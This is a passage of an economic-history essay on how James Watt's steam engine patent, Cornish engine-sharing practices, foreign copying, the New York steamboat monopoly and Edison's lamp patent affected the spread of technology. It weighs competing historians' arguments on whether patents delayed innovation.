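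The two engines also started from different positions. Newcomen's first customers had never seen a steam engine, and hardly anyone knew how to build one. When Watt began selling, Britain had already built more than 500 engines and had foundries and experienced mechanics. Nuvolari and colleagues themselves credit the firm's organisation and marketing as well as the engine's lower fuel consumption. Still, a patented engine did not have to spread slowly. Both engines spent their first quarter of a century under patent, and in that time Watt's firm built about five times as many as the Proprietors and their licensees.

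To explain why some counties built more engines than others between 1775 and 1800, the study then related each county's engine count to the price of coal, the output of local mines, the number of ironworks, mills and waterwheels, the population, and the number of steam patents taken out by residents. The patent count was a rough measure of local engineering skill.

In the 41 counties with known coal prices, a one-shilling increase in the price was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines but had no clear effect on the number of Watt engines. The study also divided all 84 counties into those with cheap coal and those with expensive coal. A county with expensive coal built 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines than a similar county with cheap coal. Expensive coal therefore deterred buyers of both engines, but it deterred Watt's buyers less. This fits with Cornwall's importance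 to the firm. Expensive coal raised the royalty on each engine but reduced the number of places where steam was worth using, and deep, flooding mines had few alternatives.

Each additional blast furnace in a county was associated with about 0.35 more Watt engines. Cotton mills had no clear effect on the number of Watt or Newcomen engines, which is surprising given how many engines went to Lancashire. Each additional steam patent held by local residents was associated with 0.4 more Newcomen engines, but had no consistent relationship with the number of Watt engines. This is probably because Newcomen engines depended on local builders, while a single firm designed Watt engines for the whole country. Watt engines were also less clustered in neighbouring counties than Newcomen engines, and some went to the South East, which had almost no Newcomen engines.

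These are correlations across counties, and they leave much of the variation unexplained. The study had no usable county figures for breweries, waterworks or canals, all of which used steam heavily. It therefore cannot separate the appeal of Watt's engine from Boulton's success in finding customers.

### Hornblower, Bull and the pirate engines

Cornish mine owners accepted the royalty gladly at first but came to hate it. They owed most in winter, when they had the most water to pump and the mines produced least, and they learned the amount only when it fell due. Several local engineers were working on improvements of their own, and they complained that Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser to them. Nuvolari links this refusal to how the firm made its money. It left most of the manufacturing to others, so the right to use the design was the main thing it had to sell.

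The best known of these engineers was Jonathan Hornblower, whose grandfather Joseph had built some of Cornwall's early Newcomen engines. In 1781 Hornblower patented a compound engine, in which steam expanded first in a small cylinder and then in a larger one, so it did more work before it condensed. But the engine still needed a condenser. Watt's patent covered every engine with a separate condenser and, on a broad reading, every engine in which steam rather than air pushed the piston.

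Watt therefore held a blocking patent. Hornblower needed Watt's permission to build his own engine, and Boulton and Watt obstructed his attempts to develop it. Historians still argue over whether the patent also delayed the use of high-pressure steam.

Other engineers ignored the patent. Some mine owners hired local men to put up unlicensed "pirate" engines, partly to challenge the patent's validity. Edward Bull placed the cylinder upside down directly over the mine shaft, which removed the need for a beam. This was a real change in design, but his engine still used Watt's condenser.

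The mine owners had more reason than the engineers to attack the patent, because annulling it would have ended all their royalty payments at once.

Boulton and Watt sued Bull in 1793. The jury found that he had infringed the patent, but left the judges to decide whether it was valid. The patent's weak point was its specification, which set out the principles of Watt's engine without a drawing. In 1795 the judges of the Court of Common Pleas split two to two. The patent stayed in force, but nobody could be sure that it would survive another trial, and many Cornish mines withheld their royalties in the meantime.

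The firm next sued Jabez Hornblower, Jonathan's brother, and his partner Maberly, who were building engines in London. A jury found against them in 1796, and they took the case to the Court of King's Bench. In January 1799 that court upheld Watt's patent, thirty years after he obtained it and less than two years before it expired.

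## Steam after Watt's patent expired, and the dispute over what it delayed

When Watt's patent expired in 1800, Boulton and Watt lost the power to decide who could build an engine with a separate condenser. Cornish mines stopped ordering from the firm, and it recalled its agent to Birmingham. According to Nuvolari, the lawsuits of the 1790s had left the firm with no goodwill in Cornwall.

The rest of the business held up well. Factories had become the firm's main market, and it had moved from collecting royalties to manufacturing and servicing engines as the patent's expiry approached. Rivals soon began building engines on Watt's principle. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, a conference paper on 1800–70, describes engine building after the expiry as far more competitive and treats Fenton, Murray and Wood as one of the leading makers. But the newcomers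 mostly aimed to build cheap engines. According to *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (Boldrin and Levine, 2008), Boulton and Watt kept their prices up for many years and their orders grew.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

Cornish mine owners had wanted to be rid of the royalty, and once it was gone they stopped worrying about coal. For about ten years they neglected the upkeep and improvement of their engines.

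In 1811 a group of mine captains, who managed the mines day to day, decided to publish a monthly report on the county's pumping engines. It gave each engine's duty, its main technical features and how its operators ran it. The captains wanted good methods to spread quickly and the engineers in charge of different engines to compete. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected captain, to compile the report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which his family continued after his death until 1904.

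Lean's reports seem to have been the first of their kind. Boulton and Watt had measured duty to work out what a mine owed them, but Lean published the figures, so any mine could see whose engine burned the least coal for the work it did and how its engineer had built it.

### How high-pressure steam saved coal

Around the time the reports began, the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick built the first of what engineers came to call Cornish pumping engines. It used high-pressure steam, or "strong steam", whereas Watt's engines used steam only slightly above atmospheric pressure.

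Trevithick had been working on high-pressure steam for years. A biography by his son, reproduced in Grace's Guide, dates his method of making small cylindrical boilers for it to 1796. In his engines of around 1800, the steam pushed the piston and then escaped into the open air. These engines needed no condenser, air pump or beam, which made them compact and cheap to install. But they burned about 25% more coal than Watt's engine, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*. That made them a poor choice for Cornish mines, where coal was expensive.

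The Cornish engine of 1812 combined strong steam with Watt's condenser. Each stroke went through four steps, known as the Cornish cycle:

1. High-pressure steam entered the cylinder above the piston, while the condenser kept a vacuum below it. The piston moved down, and the beam lifted the heavy pump rods at its other end.
2. A valve shut off the steam early in the stroke. The steam already in the cylinder kept expanding and pushed the piston the rest of the way.
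3. A second valve connected the two ends of the cylinder, so the pressure above and below the piston became equal. The weight of the rods then pulled the piston back up, and the descending rods forced water up the mine.
4. A third valve let the used steam, which was now below the piston, into the condenser, and the cycle began again.

The saving came from the second step. If the pressure of the steam falls in proportion as its volume grows, and r is the number of times the volume multiplies, then

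work with expansion ÷ work without expansion = 1 + ln r.

Steam that expands to three times its volume does about 2.1 times (1 + ln 3) as much work as the same steam without expansion. Real engines gained less because the steam lost heat and the moving parts caused friction.

Watt himself had introduced expansive working by 1788, but at low pressure it was as likely to lose power as to gain it. Steam at 15 pounds per square inch drops to 5 pounds when its volume triples, which leaves little force to move the piston. Steam that starts at 45 pounds still has 15 pounds after the same expansion.

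Duty rose for more than thirty years. William Pole, whose treatise on the Cornish engine appeared in 1844, compared engines of his day with those of 1821. The table compares his figures with Watt's best and shows how much water one bushel of coal would raise from a mine 100 feet deep.

| Engines | Duty (millions) | Water raised 100 feet (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Watt's mature design | 26 | 116 |
| Cornish average, 1821 | 28 | 125 |
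| Best Cornish engines, 1821 | 47 | 210 |
| Cornish average, early 1840s | over 50 | over 223 |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 100 | over 446 |

Pole found it hard to say who had made these gains, or when. Engineers had gradually raised the pressure, cut off the steam earlier, enlarged the boilers, insulated the hot parts and improved the pumps.

### Why rivals shared their results

The economist Robert Allen coined the term collective invention for rival firms openly sharing designs and results and building on one another's improvements. He found ironmasters doing this in Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. They told competitors how tall their blast furnaces were and how hot the blast was. As they built taller furnaces and used hotter blasts, fuel consumption fell. Nuvolari argues that engineers in Cornwall had done the same with steam engines, and he gives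 three reasons.

Nobody could yet calculate how an engine would perform. Scientists had no theory that explained why high-pressure steam saved fuel, and performance depended on the boiler, the valves, the pumps and much else. Engines ran day and night, so a weakness in a new part might show only after months of use. Engineers therefore had to make small changes to designs that already worked, and they learned more from the records of sixty engines than from those of one.

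The ownership of the mines also encouraged the sharing of technical knowledge. Investors, known as adventurers, usually divided a mine into 64 shares and met every two or three months to split the profits or cover the losses. They could sell their shares easily, and many held shares in several mines. An investor in five mines lost nothing when a method that saved coal at one spread to the other four. Engineers gained too, because mine captains hired them one job at a time and a high published duty advertised their work.

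Nuvolari's last reason is the county's experience with Boulton and Watt. In 1830 the mine entrepreneur John Taylor wrote that nobody who had improved the engines since their time had made money from it, so the engineers should at least get the credit. He added that the adventurers did not favour any one engineer or engine maker.

Bessen and Nuvolari (2019), in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, explain why sharing improvements need not destroy profits. Suppose a ton of a product costs £10 to make with old machines and £6 with new ones, leaving aside the cost of the machines. As long as the market still needs the output of the old machines, the price stays at £10 or more, and a firm with new machines earns at least £4 a ton. If the firm finds an improvement that cuts its cost to £5, it earns at least £5 a ton, and it still does after telling a neighbour, because the price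 has not changed. The argument fails once firms with new machines can supply the whole market. It probably fits mines well, since the ore in the ground limited how much each mine could produce.

Patent records support Nuvolari's account, though less strongly than they first appear to. He counts 873 British steam engine patents between 1750 and 1852, of which Cornish engineers took out only 14, or under 2%, though he considers Cornwall the liveliest centre of steam engineering. In a later count, in *Data for engineering design*, he puts Cornwall's share at 9.4% up to 1812 and 0.9% afterwards. But of the first 14 patents, eight date from before the *Reporter* and six, including three by Trevithick, from after it. Cornish engineers patented somewhat less than before, but Cornwall's share also fell because engineers elsewhere patented far more.

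Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. Arthur Woolf patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1804. In 1812 he moved from London back to Cornwall and offered it on terms like Boulton and Watt's, for a share of the coal saved. One of his engines reached a duty of 56 million in 1816, a record at the time, yet most mines waited for the patent to expire in 1818. Woolf did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823, and he prospered as an engineer. By 1828 he was responsible for 17 of the 60 engines in the monthly reports. James Sims, who patented another compound engine in 1841, had the second-best duty in the *Reporter* but found few customers.

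Nuvolari credits sharing with the rapid rise in duty, but the Cornish engine appeared at almost the same time as the *Reporter*. Copper mining was also expanding, so mines were buying new engines. When the industry went into recession after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell, even though the reports continued.

### Boldrin and Levine's case against the patent

Cornwall's progress after 1811 raises the question of whether it could have come sooner. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine open their book by arguing that Watt's patent held back steam power. They write that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent lasted and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it. Fuel efficiency changed little under the patent but improved about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

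They blame the patent for blocking other inventors. Any better engine needed a condenser, so Trevithick, Woolf and others kept their inventions idle until 1800 for fear of being sued, as Jonathan Hornblower had been. They consider the high-pressure engine the most important invention the patent delayed. They also think the patent lasted longer than Watt needed, because his business had broken even by 1783. They quote Frederic Scherer, an economist who generally supports patents, as concluding that the refusal to license the condenser "clearly retarded the development and introduction of improvements".

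Steady growth could explain the horsepower figures, just as it could explain the engine counts before and after the Savery patent. Growth of 5.7% a year throughout both periods would produce the whole difference between 750 and 4,000.

The same kind of comparison can also make Watt's patent look beneficial. Britain built about 67 engines a year between 1775 and 1800, six times the rate of the previous forty years, when nobody held a patent on the Newcomen engine. By Boldrin and Levine's reasoning, Watt's patent would deserve the credit for the increase. That rate is also hard to reconcile with their statement that few steam engines were built during Watt's monopoly.

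Their efficiency figures have similar problems. The duty of Watt's own pumping engines rose by 44% under the patent. Even if the best engines had reached a duty of 100 million by 1835, a fivefold improvement would mean they started from 20 million, which is less than Watt had achieved. Either the fivefold figure compares ordinary engines with the best ones, or part of the improvement only made up for the neglect after 1800.

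Hornblower's compound engine is a stronger example, because he did need Watt's permission to build it. Boldrin and Levine call it a substantial improvement on Watt's engine and the basis for later development, but this was not true in Cornwall. *The Development of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari and Verbong, 2001) describes an 1824 trial in which John Taylor had Woolf build a compound engine and a single-cylinder Cornish engine to compare them. The compound engine reached 40 million and the simpler, cheaper Cornish engine 42 million. Woolf himself went back to single cylinders. Compound engines did better elsewhere, but English engineers took them up only after 1845, long after Watt's patents had expired.

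### Selgin and Turner's replies

In a 2003 lecture, Boldrin and Levine claimed that Watt's patent delayed the Industrial Revolution by as much as two decades. The economists George Selgin and John Turner have answered them three times. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), Selgin and Turner replied that the claim rested on a distorted summary of the history.

In their 2008 book, Boldrin and Levine thanked Selgin and Turner for their corrections and softened the claim. They had written in an early draft of the chapter that the evidence suggested a setback of "a decade or two". In the published version, they ask whether there was a setback, but still say that the patent likely delayed the mass adoption of steam. Selgin and Turner found many of the old faults in the new version in *Watt, Again?* (2009).

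Selgin and Turner later made their fullest argument in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011). They agree that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800, but deny that the patent was the reason. They point out that engineers widely believed high-pressure steam was too dangerous. The patent may even have sped up the development of these engines, because Trevithick wanted one that did not infringe it and so returned to the supposedly obsolete idea of an engine without a condenser.

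High-pressure steam was dangerous because a bursting boiler threw out metal fragments and scalding steam that could kill anyone nearby. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the technology, reports that Watt spoke against strong steam at every opportunity, and that some people have accused him of protecting his business. If his warnings discouraged other engineers, his reputation may have delayed high-pressure steam even without the patent.

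Whether Watt's patent could have blocked Trevithick's engine depends on what it covered. Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, a blog post on the dispute, summarises Selgin and Turner's argument that English law allowed patents only on specific devices, not on general ideas. Watt's device was the condenser, so anyone was free to build an engine without one. Langlois found this persuasive and adds that metalworkers could not yet make boilers and engines fit for high pressure.

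Engineers in the 1790s could not have been so sure. Watt's specification had mentioned engines that worked "by the force of steam only", and the courts did not settle the patent's validity until 1799. Trevithick's dates are consistent with either side of the dispute. He was apparently working on high-pressure steam by 1796, which fits Selgin and Turner's account, but he and his partner Andrew Vivian took out their patent only in 1802, after Watt's had expired.

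Historians also disagree about how Boulton and Watt behaved. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, uses new archival material to argue that they were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license the condenser. He considers the patent an almost ideal example of how patents encourage people to develop and sell new technology. Nuvolari and Scherer both stress the firm's refusal to license. The two accounts may describe different years. The firm could have refused for a long time before it became willing to license, and the delay would still have harmed an engineer with an improvement to sell.

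Watt's improved engine had added little to the British economy by 1800. Langlois cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's calculation that national income that year would have been only 0.1% lower without it. If the whole invention was worth so little by then, a higher price for it cannot have delayed the Industrial Revolution by decades.

That calculation leaves out any harm the patent did by delaying later engines. *The Emergence of High-Pressure Cornish Engines* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) dates steam's revolutionary effect on the economy to the nineteenth century, when engines approached their maximum efficiency. So the dispute depends more on when the high-pressure engine arrived than on the price of Watt's engine.

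### The ten-year pause and the Lancashire mills

Cornish steam engines got worse for about ten years after Watt's patent expired. If the patent had been the main obstacle to better engines, they should have improved quickly, because Cornish mines had the most expensive coal, many capable engineers and a long-standing grievance about blocked inventions.

The pause counts against Boldrin and Levine's argument, but not decisively. Cornish engineers did respond to the expiry, taking out five steam-engine patents between 1802 and 1805, compared with only two between 1781 and 1800. Those new patents may have put buyers off, as Woolf's later did. Although the mines were now free to use better designs, they had lost the one firm that had supervised their engines, and until Lean began his reports they had nothing to replace it and help them judge which designs were better.

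Lancashire is a harder case for Boldrin and Levine. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, find that the high-pressure expansive engine did not spread widely outside Cornwall. Lancashire in particular kept Watt's low-pressure engine, although engineers everywhere were discussing the Cornish design's fuel savings. Trevithick had not patented that design, and Lean published the results every month. Low-pressure engines were still the usual choice outside Cornwall until at least the late 1840s, nearly fifty years after Watt's patent expired.

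Many engineers in other districts did not believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory, which treated heat as a kind of fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. More than twenty years earlier, Woolf had reported 56 million, but Palmer concluded that the reports must be wrong. A year later Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, called the reports "gross exaggerations". Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, regards Lean's reports as a good source for measuring the engines' performance.

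Fear also played a part. The Manchester engineer William Fairbairn, an early advocate of high-pressure steam, wrote that he had contended for many years with the "fears and prejudices" of manufacturers. This supports Selgin and Turner's view that the danger held engineers back. The danger cannot be the whole explanation, because Cornish mine operators accepted it from 1812.

The price of coal probably explains the difference. Lancashire mills were close to coalfields, so they had less to gain from a more fuel-efficient engine, and the engineer John Farey complained of their "apathy as to consumption of fuel". A cotton mill also needed steadier motion than a pump, but an engine working expansively pushed hard at the start of each stroke and weakly at the end.

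The Lancashire mills did not copy the *Reporter* either. Engineers suggested similar reports for the textile districts several times without result. In 1855 steam users in Manchester founded an association to report on the safety and efficiency of their boilers, using Lean's reports as a model. It identified its members by number instead of name, and only a small portion of steam users joined. Mill owners competed with one another to sell cloth, and they did not usually own shares in one another's mills.

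Cheap alternatives may have limited the demand for any steam engine in other industries. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) re-examines earlier estimates that steam remained rare outside cotton and mining until at least 1870, largely because wind and water power could still compete on cost. If those estimates are even roughly right, Watt's patent cannot have been what kept most industries from using steam.

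The evidence rules out the claim that Watt's patent delayed the Industrial Revolution by two decades. It also shows that free access to a better engine was not enough to make people use it. The patent did stop Cornish engineers from lawfully selling improved condensing engines before 1800, and mine owners paid more for Watt's engine than they would have in an open market. High-pressure steam might have arrived a few years earlier without the patent, but this is uncertain because nobody knows how many engineers would have risked trying it in the 1790s if the law had clearly allowed it.

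## Steam outside Britain and the New York steamboat monopoly

Watt's patent had no force in France or Prussia. A builder there needed Watt's permission only if the local ruler had granted Watt an exclusive right, so Boulton and Watt usually asked for one before selling an engine abroad. When an inquiry came from Prussia in 1778, Watt demanded exclusive rights for at least fourteen years. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*, a chapter from John Lord's 1923 history of the period, says the firm's foreign negotiations usually failed over this demand. It counts only four of the firm's engines outside England in 1800, two in France and two at Cadiz. This count is probably too low, since a Watt engine began pumping at Blijdorp, near Rotterdam, in 1787, but the foreign business was clearly small.

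### The bans on emigration and machinery exports

Britain also tried to keep its industrial skills at home. An act of 1718 forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and set a penalty for enticing them away. The government chiefly feared losing iron founders and watchmakers, according to an extract from a history published by Grove Atlantic, which dates the act to 1719. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists several later acts on textiles, passed between 1749 and 1782, and two on the metal trades, passed in 1785 and 1786. The 1786 act also banned exports of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods.

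Steam engines could legally be exported from Britain. Boulton and Watt shipped one to Paris in 1779, when Britain and France were at war, and the obstacles were passports, a temporary embargo on shipping and enemy privateers. In a Commons debate in May 1826, recorded in Hansard, an MP who wanted to repeal the export ban pointed out that it already allowed steam engines to be exported. The law was a bigger obstacle to foreigners who wanted to hire a British engine builder.

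Even the machines that the law covered were hard to stop. The MP Joseph Hume told the Commons in 1825 that customs officers struggled to tell banned machinery from permitted machinery, according to Hansard. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Emigrants lied about their trades. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, wrote home in 1817 that the American customs officers had asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England. He answered with a line of verse to the effect that an oath binds the man who imposes it, and the officers liked it so much that they wrote it down.

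Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 but kept the restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. As an MP argued in December 1826 (Hansard), this gave machine makers a reason to emigrate, because they could take their skills abroad but could not export what they made at home. In the 1843 repeal debate, a speaker called the ban "nugatory" in practice (Hansard).

### The Périer brothers at Chaillot

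In April 1778 the King's Council granted Boulton and Watt an exclusive right in France, on condition that their engine first prove superior in a trial before experts from the Royal Academy of Sciences. The trial never took place, and *Obtaining a Royal Privilege in France for the Watt Engine, 1776-1786* concludes that the privilege was useless.

Meanwhile Jacques-Constantin Périer and his brother had founded a company to supply Paris with water from the Seine. Périer came to England early in 1779, watched a Watt engine at work in Shadwell and ordered a large one. He offered to pay in cash or in shares of the water company, and Boulton and Watt chose cash. The engine started work in 1781 at Chaillot, then just outside Paris, but Boulton and Watt were still asking for their money five years later.

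The partners had thought selling to France was fairly safe even without a patent, because the French might discover how the engine worked but could not make one without John Wilkinson, whose ironworks bored the cylinders. This protection depended on Wilkinson's loyalty, and he had his own reasons for pleasing Périer. He had contracted to supply the water company with forty miles of iron pipe, and he owned some of its shares. In February 1783 Boulton discovered that an engine lying at Wilkinson's works was for Périer, who meant to send it to the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and he wrote to Watt warning him not to trust iron founders.

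According to Grace's Guide, Périer also copied the Chaillot engine in his own workshops without paying royalties. The brothers built an engine for the naval hospital at Rochefort in 1783, though Wilkinson supplied castings for that one too, according to Grace's Guide. France therefore had a working, locally built Watt engine seven years after Watt's first commercial engines started in 1776, but it still relied on an English foundry.

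### The Prussian engine at Hettstedt

Prussia tried to learn how to build Watt's engine without buying one. Frederick the Great wanted steam power to drain his mines, so he sent officials to England to find out how the engine was built. Boulton's later account of their methods begins in January 1779, when a mining official named Carl Friedrich Bückling tried to bribe two men erecting an engine at Chelsea. It ends in 1786, when Baron Stein tried to take notes on an engine at a London brewery and to persuade one of the same two men to leave the country with him.

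Boulton said that both attempts failed. Grace's Guide's *William Richards (Hettstedt)* reports that Bückling and a colleague, Jakob Waitz, visited Birmingham and successfully bribed a worker for drawings. The accounts may not conflict, because Boulton could only list the bribes he had heard about.

A workshop formed in 1783 at Hettstedt, in the Mansfeld copper district, took two years to build Germany's first Watt-type steam engine, which started on 23 August 1785. Wagenbreth (1986), in *200 Jahre erste deutsche Dampfmaschine Wattscher Bauart*, reports that German workers built the whole of the original engine from German materials. Historians had long believed that its cylinder came from England, because an English cylinder from the engine still survives. The mine imported that cylinder in 1788, when more water was coming in and it needed a wider one, which was easier to buy than to make.

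In 1786 Bückling also persuaded a British engineer, William Richards, to come and work in the district, although British law still forbade craftsmen to emigrate. Richards stayed until he died in 1831, and his son carried on his work.

| Engine | Started or built | Years after 1776 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaillot | 1781 | 5 | Bought from Boulton and Watt |
| Rochefort | 1783 | 7 | Copied from the Chaillot engine, with English castings |
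| Hettstedt | 1785 | 9 | Visits, attempted bribery and probably stolen drawings; local materials |

These lags were short compared with the life of Watt's British patent. The first copies were running in France and Prussia at least fifteen years before an English builder could lawfully sell an engine with a separate condenser.

### From one engine to an industry

Germany had steam engines long before the one at Hettstedt. A Newcomen engine worked in the prince's gardens at Kassel in 1722, ten years after the first successful one in England. Three German mines tried Newcomen engines between 1744 and 1770, but none of these engines ran for long or led other mines to buy one.

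Successors to the Hettstedt engine came slowly. Wagenbreth lists about a dozen engines that started running in Germany between 1785 and 1802, at least five of them built by Bückling. The list covers only landmarks, but Britain built far more engines, about 1,700 in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. Most of Bückling's later customers were saltworks, which needed to pump brine. A Berlin cotton mill installed an engine in 1797 and shut it down after three years. Germany had taken nine years to copy Watt's engine, and it took another seventeen to begin building engines commercially, when Franz Dinnendahl set up in Essen in 1802. Berlin got its first engine factory in 1816.

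Buyers needed more than drawings to keep an engine running. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* observes that foreign countries often bought machines or learned the designs and still needed experienced engineers. Even a friendly buyer needed a great deal of explanation. Verbruggen, who has studied the arrival of steam in the Netherlands, identified 346 letters between Watt and his contact there, Van Liender.

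A small market made it harder to keep such people in work. Boulton had turned down three English counties as too small a market, and a builder in Prussia faced the same difficulty. France had perhaps twenty steam engines in the late 1770s, about one for every thirty in Britain. With so few customers, a foundry could hardly justify the tools and trained men needed to bore large cylinders accurately, so it made more sense to import the occasional cylinder.

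Steam was also expensive to run. In the 1830s coal cost about 36 shillings a ton in French manufacturing districts, while a British mill near a coalfield might pay 6. A conventional low-pressure mill engine of about 1840 burned 14 pounds of coal per horsepower in an hour. Over a working year of 3,800 hours that comes to

14 × 3,800 ÷ 2,240 = 23.75 tons per horsepower.

The British mill would pay about £7 a year for this coal and the French mill about £43. An engine of Arthur Woolf's high-pressure compound type burned only 5 pounds of coal an hour, which would cut the French bill to about £15. That was still about twice what the British mill would pay with a much less efficient engine. Better designs therefore made steam more attractive in France without removing Britain's advantage.

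The same calculation explains why France adopted Woolf's engine decades before Lancashire did. Woolf's former partner, Humphrey Edwards, moved to France in the 1810s and took out an importation patent, which rewarded the person who introduced a foreign invention. One estimate from the time put the number of these engines at work in France by 1824 at about 300. Other French firms took up the design when Edwards's patent expired. But coal was cheap at Eschweiler, so a colliery there installed a Newcomen engine in 1793, even though Germans had built a Watt engine at Hettstedt eight years earlier.

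### The New York monopoly

In the United States, the longest-lasting exclusive right in steam navigation came from a state legislature rather than a patent. In 1798 New York gave Robert Livingston, a wealthy landowner and politician, the sole right to run steamboats on its waters if he could produce one that worked. He failed until he partnered with the inventor Robert Fulton. In August 1807 Fulton's boat, powered by a Boulton and Watt engine, went from New York to Albany, about 150 miles up the Hudson, in 32 hours.

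The grant covered every boat moved by steam, whoever had designed it. As with Savery's patent, rivals could not avoid it by inventing a different design. A law of 1808 extended the grant by five years for each further boat the partners launched, up to a total of thirty years, and required anyone running an unlicensed steamboat to forfeit it to them.

Rivals appeared almost at once. John Stevens, Livingston's brother-in-law, finished a steamboat in 1808 but sent it by sea to the Delaware River, where he could run it freely. In 1810 Daniel French demonstrated a steam ferry between Jersey City and Manhattan. According to *High-Pressure, Part I*, it had a light high-pressure engine and crossed at about six miles an hour, but the ferry operators gave the contract to Fulton, who held the monopoly. A group in Albany launched two boats on the Hudson in 1811, and New York's highest court ruled against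 them in 1812.

The neighbouring states of New Jersey and Connecticut retaliated by passing laws against the monopoly's boats, so a service between two states could not always obey both states' laws. Some competitors chose to pay for a licence. Aaron Ogden, a former governor of New Jersey, bought one in 1815 to run between New York and Elizabethtown, New Jersey.

His former partner, Thomas Gibbons, started a competing service on the route in 1818. Gibbons had no licence from the monopoly, but he had a federal one under a 1793 act on coastal shipping. Ogden sued, and the New York courts ordered Gibbons to stop. In *Gibbons v. Ogden*, decided in March 1824, the US Supreme Court overturned that order. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Congress's power over commerce between the states included navigation, and that a federal licence overrode the state's grant. New York's own courts ended what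 remained of the monopoly in 1825.

The partners and their heirs kept exclusive control of steam navigation in New York for seventeen years after the first voyage. They lost it because of a conflict between state and federal authority. Neither a better boat nor the size of the market had been enough to break the monopoly.

Competitors entered quickly afterwards. Histories often report that the number of steamboats serving New York rose from six to 43 within about a year, and that the fare to New Haven fell from five dollars to three. Both figures are rough, and some of the new boats would probably have come anyway as the city grew. Open entry also did not guarantee that fares would stay low. In the 1830s the main Hudson operators formed an association to keep prices up, and when Cornelius Vanderbilt, who had once captained a boat for Gibbons, undercut them, they paid him to leave the river.

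### The western rivers

Livingston and Fulton tried to repeat their New York success on the Mississippi. In 1811 Livingston obtained a monopoly in the territory around New Orleans, where his brother was the leading lawyer. Their first boat there, the *New Orleans*, entered regular service to Natchez in 1812. But the partners had used an enlarged version of their Hudson design, which was poorly suited to the shallow, turbulent Mississippi. The *New Orleans* ran aground and was lost in 1814, and another of their boats burned in 1816.

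News of the boat's profits had already reached Brownsville, Pennsylvania, far upstream and outside the monopoly's territory. Local investors raised $11,000 in 1813 and hired French, who had moved west after disappointments in the east. Their *Enterprise* went down to New Orleans in December 1814 with supplies for the army defending the city against the British. General Andrew Jackson helped its captain, Henry Shreve, avoid the monopoly's legal action. In May 1815 Shreve set off on the 2,000-mile journey back upstream, which no steamboat had made before.

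Shreve's next boat, the *Washington*, had a much larger engine by French. Its boiler exploded on the first voyage and killed ten people, but Shreve repaired the boat and put it back in service. In 1817 a New Orleans judge refused to consider the monopoly's suit against him, and after that the monopoly was little threat to anyone else. The exclusive right had lasted six years, about a third as long as in New York. It may have ended sooner partly because westerners hated the claim and builders upstream were beyond its reach, while every boat using New York's harbour was subject to the state's courts.

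High-pressure engines suited the western rivers because they were light. A 24-horsepower engine designed by the Philadelphia engineer Oliver Evans weighed half a ton, about a quarter as much as a Watt engine of the same power, and cost about half as much to build. It burned more fuel, but wood was plentiful along the banks. Owners tried many other arrangements, including low-pressure engines, and the high-pressure boat with a horizontal cylinder became standard only in the 1830s. The historian Louis Hunter found that most of this development happened outside the patent system and that nobody recorded who made the improvements.

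*High-Pressure, Part I* counts 69 steamboats on the western rivers in 1820 and 187 in 1830. The first ones charged as much as keelboats, about five dollars to carry a hundred pounds upstream from New Orleans to Louisville. The rate fell to about 60 cents by the early 1830s and to as little as 15 cents in the 1840s. Competition must have passed much of the saving on to shippers, but some of the saving came from other improvements. From 1824 the federal government paid to clear sunken trees from the rivers, fuel depots shortened the stops, and better boats cut the record time for the upstream trip from sixteen and a half days in 1819 to just over seven in 1833.

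## Edison's lamp patent and the spread of electric power

Thomas Edison's US patent on the incandescent lamp ran from January 1880 to November 1894, but rivals sold the same kind of lamp for most of that time. No appeal court upheld the patent until October 1892. Watt's patent had also passed its last court test late, less than two years before it expired, but by October 1892 Edison's rivals had already taken about half the market.

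### What Edison claimed

An incandescent lamp gives light when an electric current heats a conductor until it glows. Earlier inventors had used thick carbon rods, which lasted only a few hours. Edison used a carbon filament, a conductor finer than sewing thread, and sealed it in a near-perfect vacuum, where it lasted about 1,000 hours.

A thin filament also has a high electrical resistance, which made it practical to light a whole district from one power station. A court opinion on OpenJurist quotes Edison as saying that earlier carbon rods had a resistance of one to four ohms. A current I delivers power I²R to a lamp of resistance R, so a one-ohm lamp needs 10 amperes to draw 100 watts, while a 100-ohm lamp needs only 1 ampere. The power lost in the supply wires also rises with the square of the current, so the same wires lose a hundredth as much power when they supply the 100-ohm lamp.

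The patent made four claims. Rivals could easily avoid three of them, which depended on a coiled filament or on Edison's way of attaching the filament to its wires. The second claim, which was harder to avoid, covered a lamp with a carbon filament, a bulb made entirely of glass, conductors passing through the glass, and a vacuum inside the bulb. A rival could escape it by leaving out any one of these.

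### Seven years in court

Other manufacturers had adopted Edison's design by about 1882. Judge Colt recounted in *Edison Electric Light Co. v. Beacon Vacuum Pump & Electrical Co.* that Edison's company waited until May 1885 to sue the United States Electric Lighting Company. The first complaint concerned only plugs and sockets, according to Katznelson and Howells in *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent*. The company added the filament patent in June 1886.

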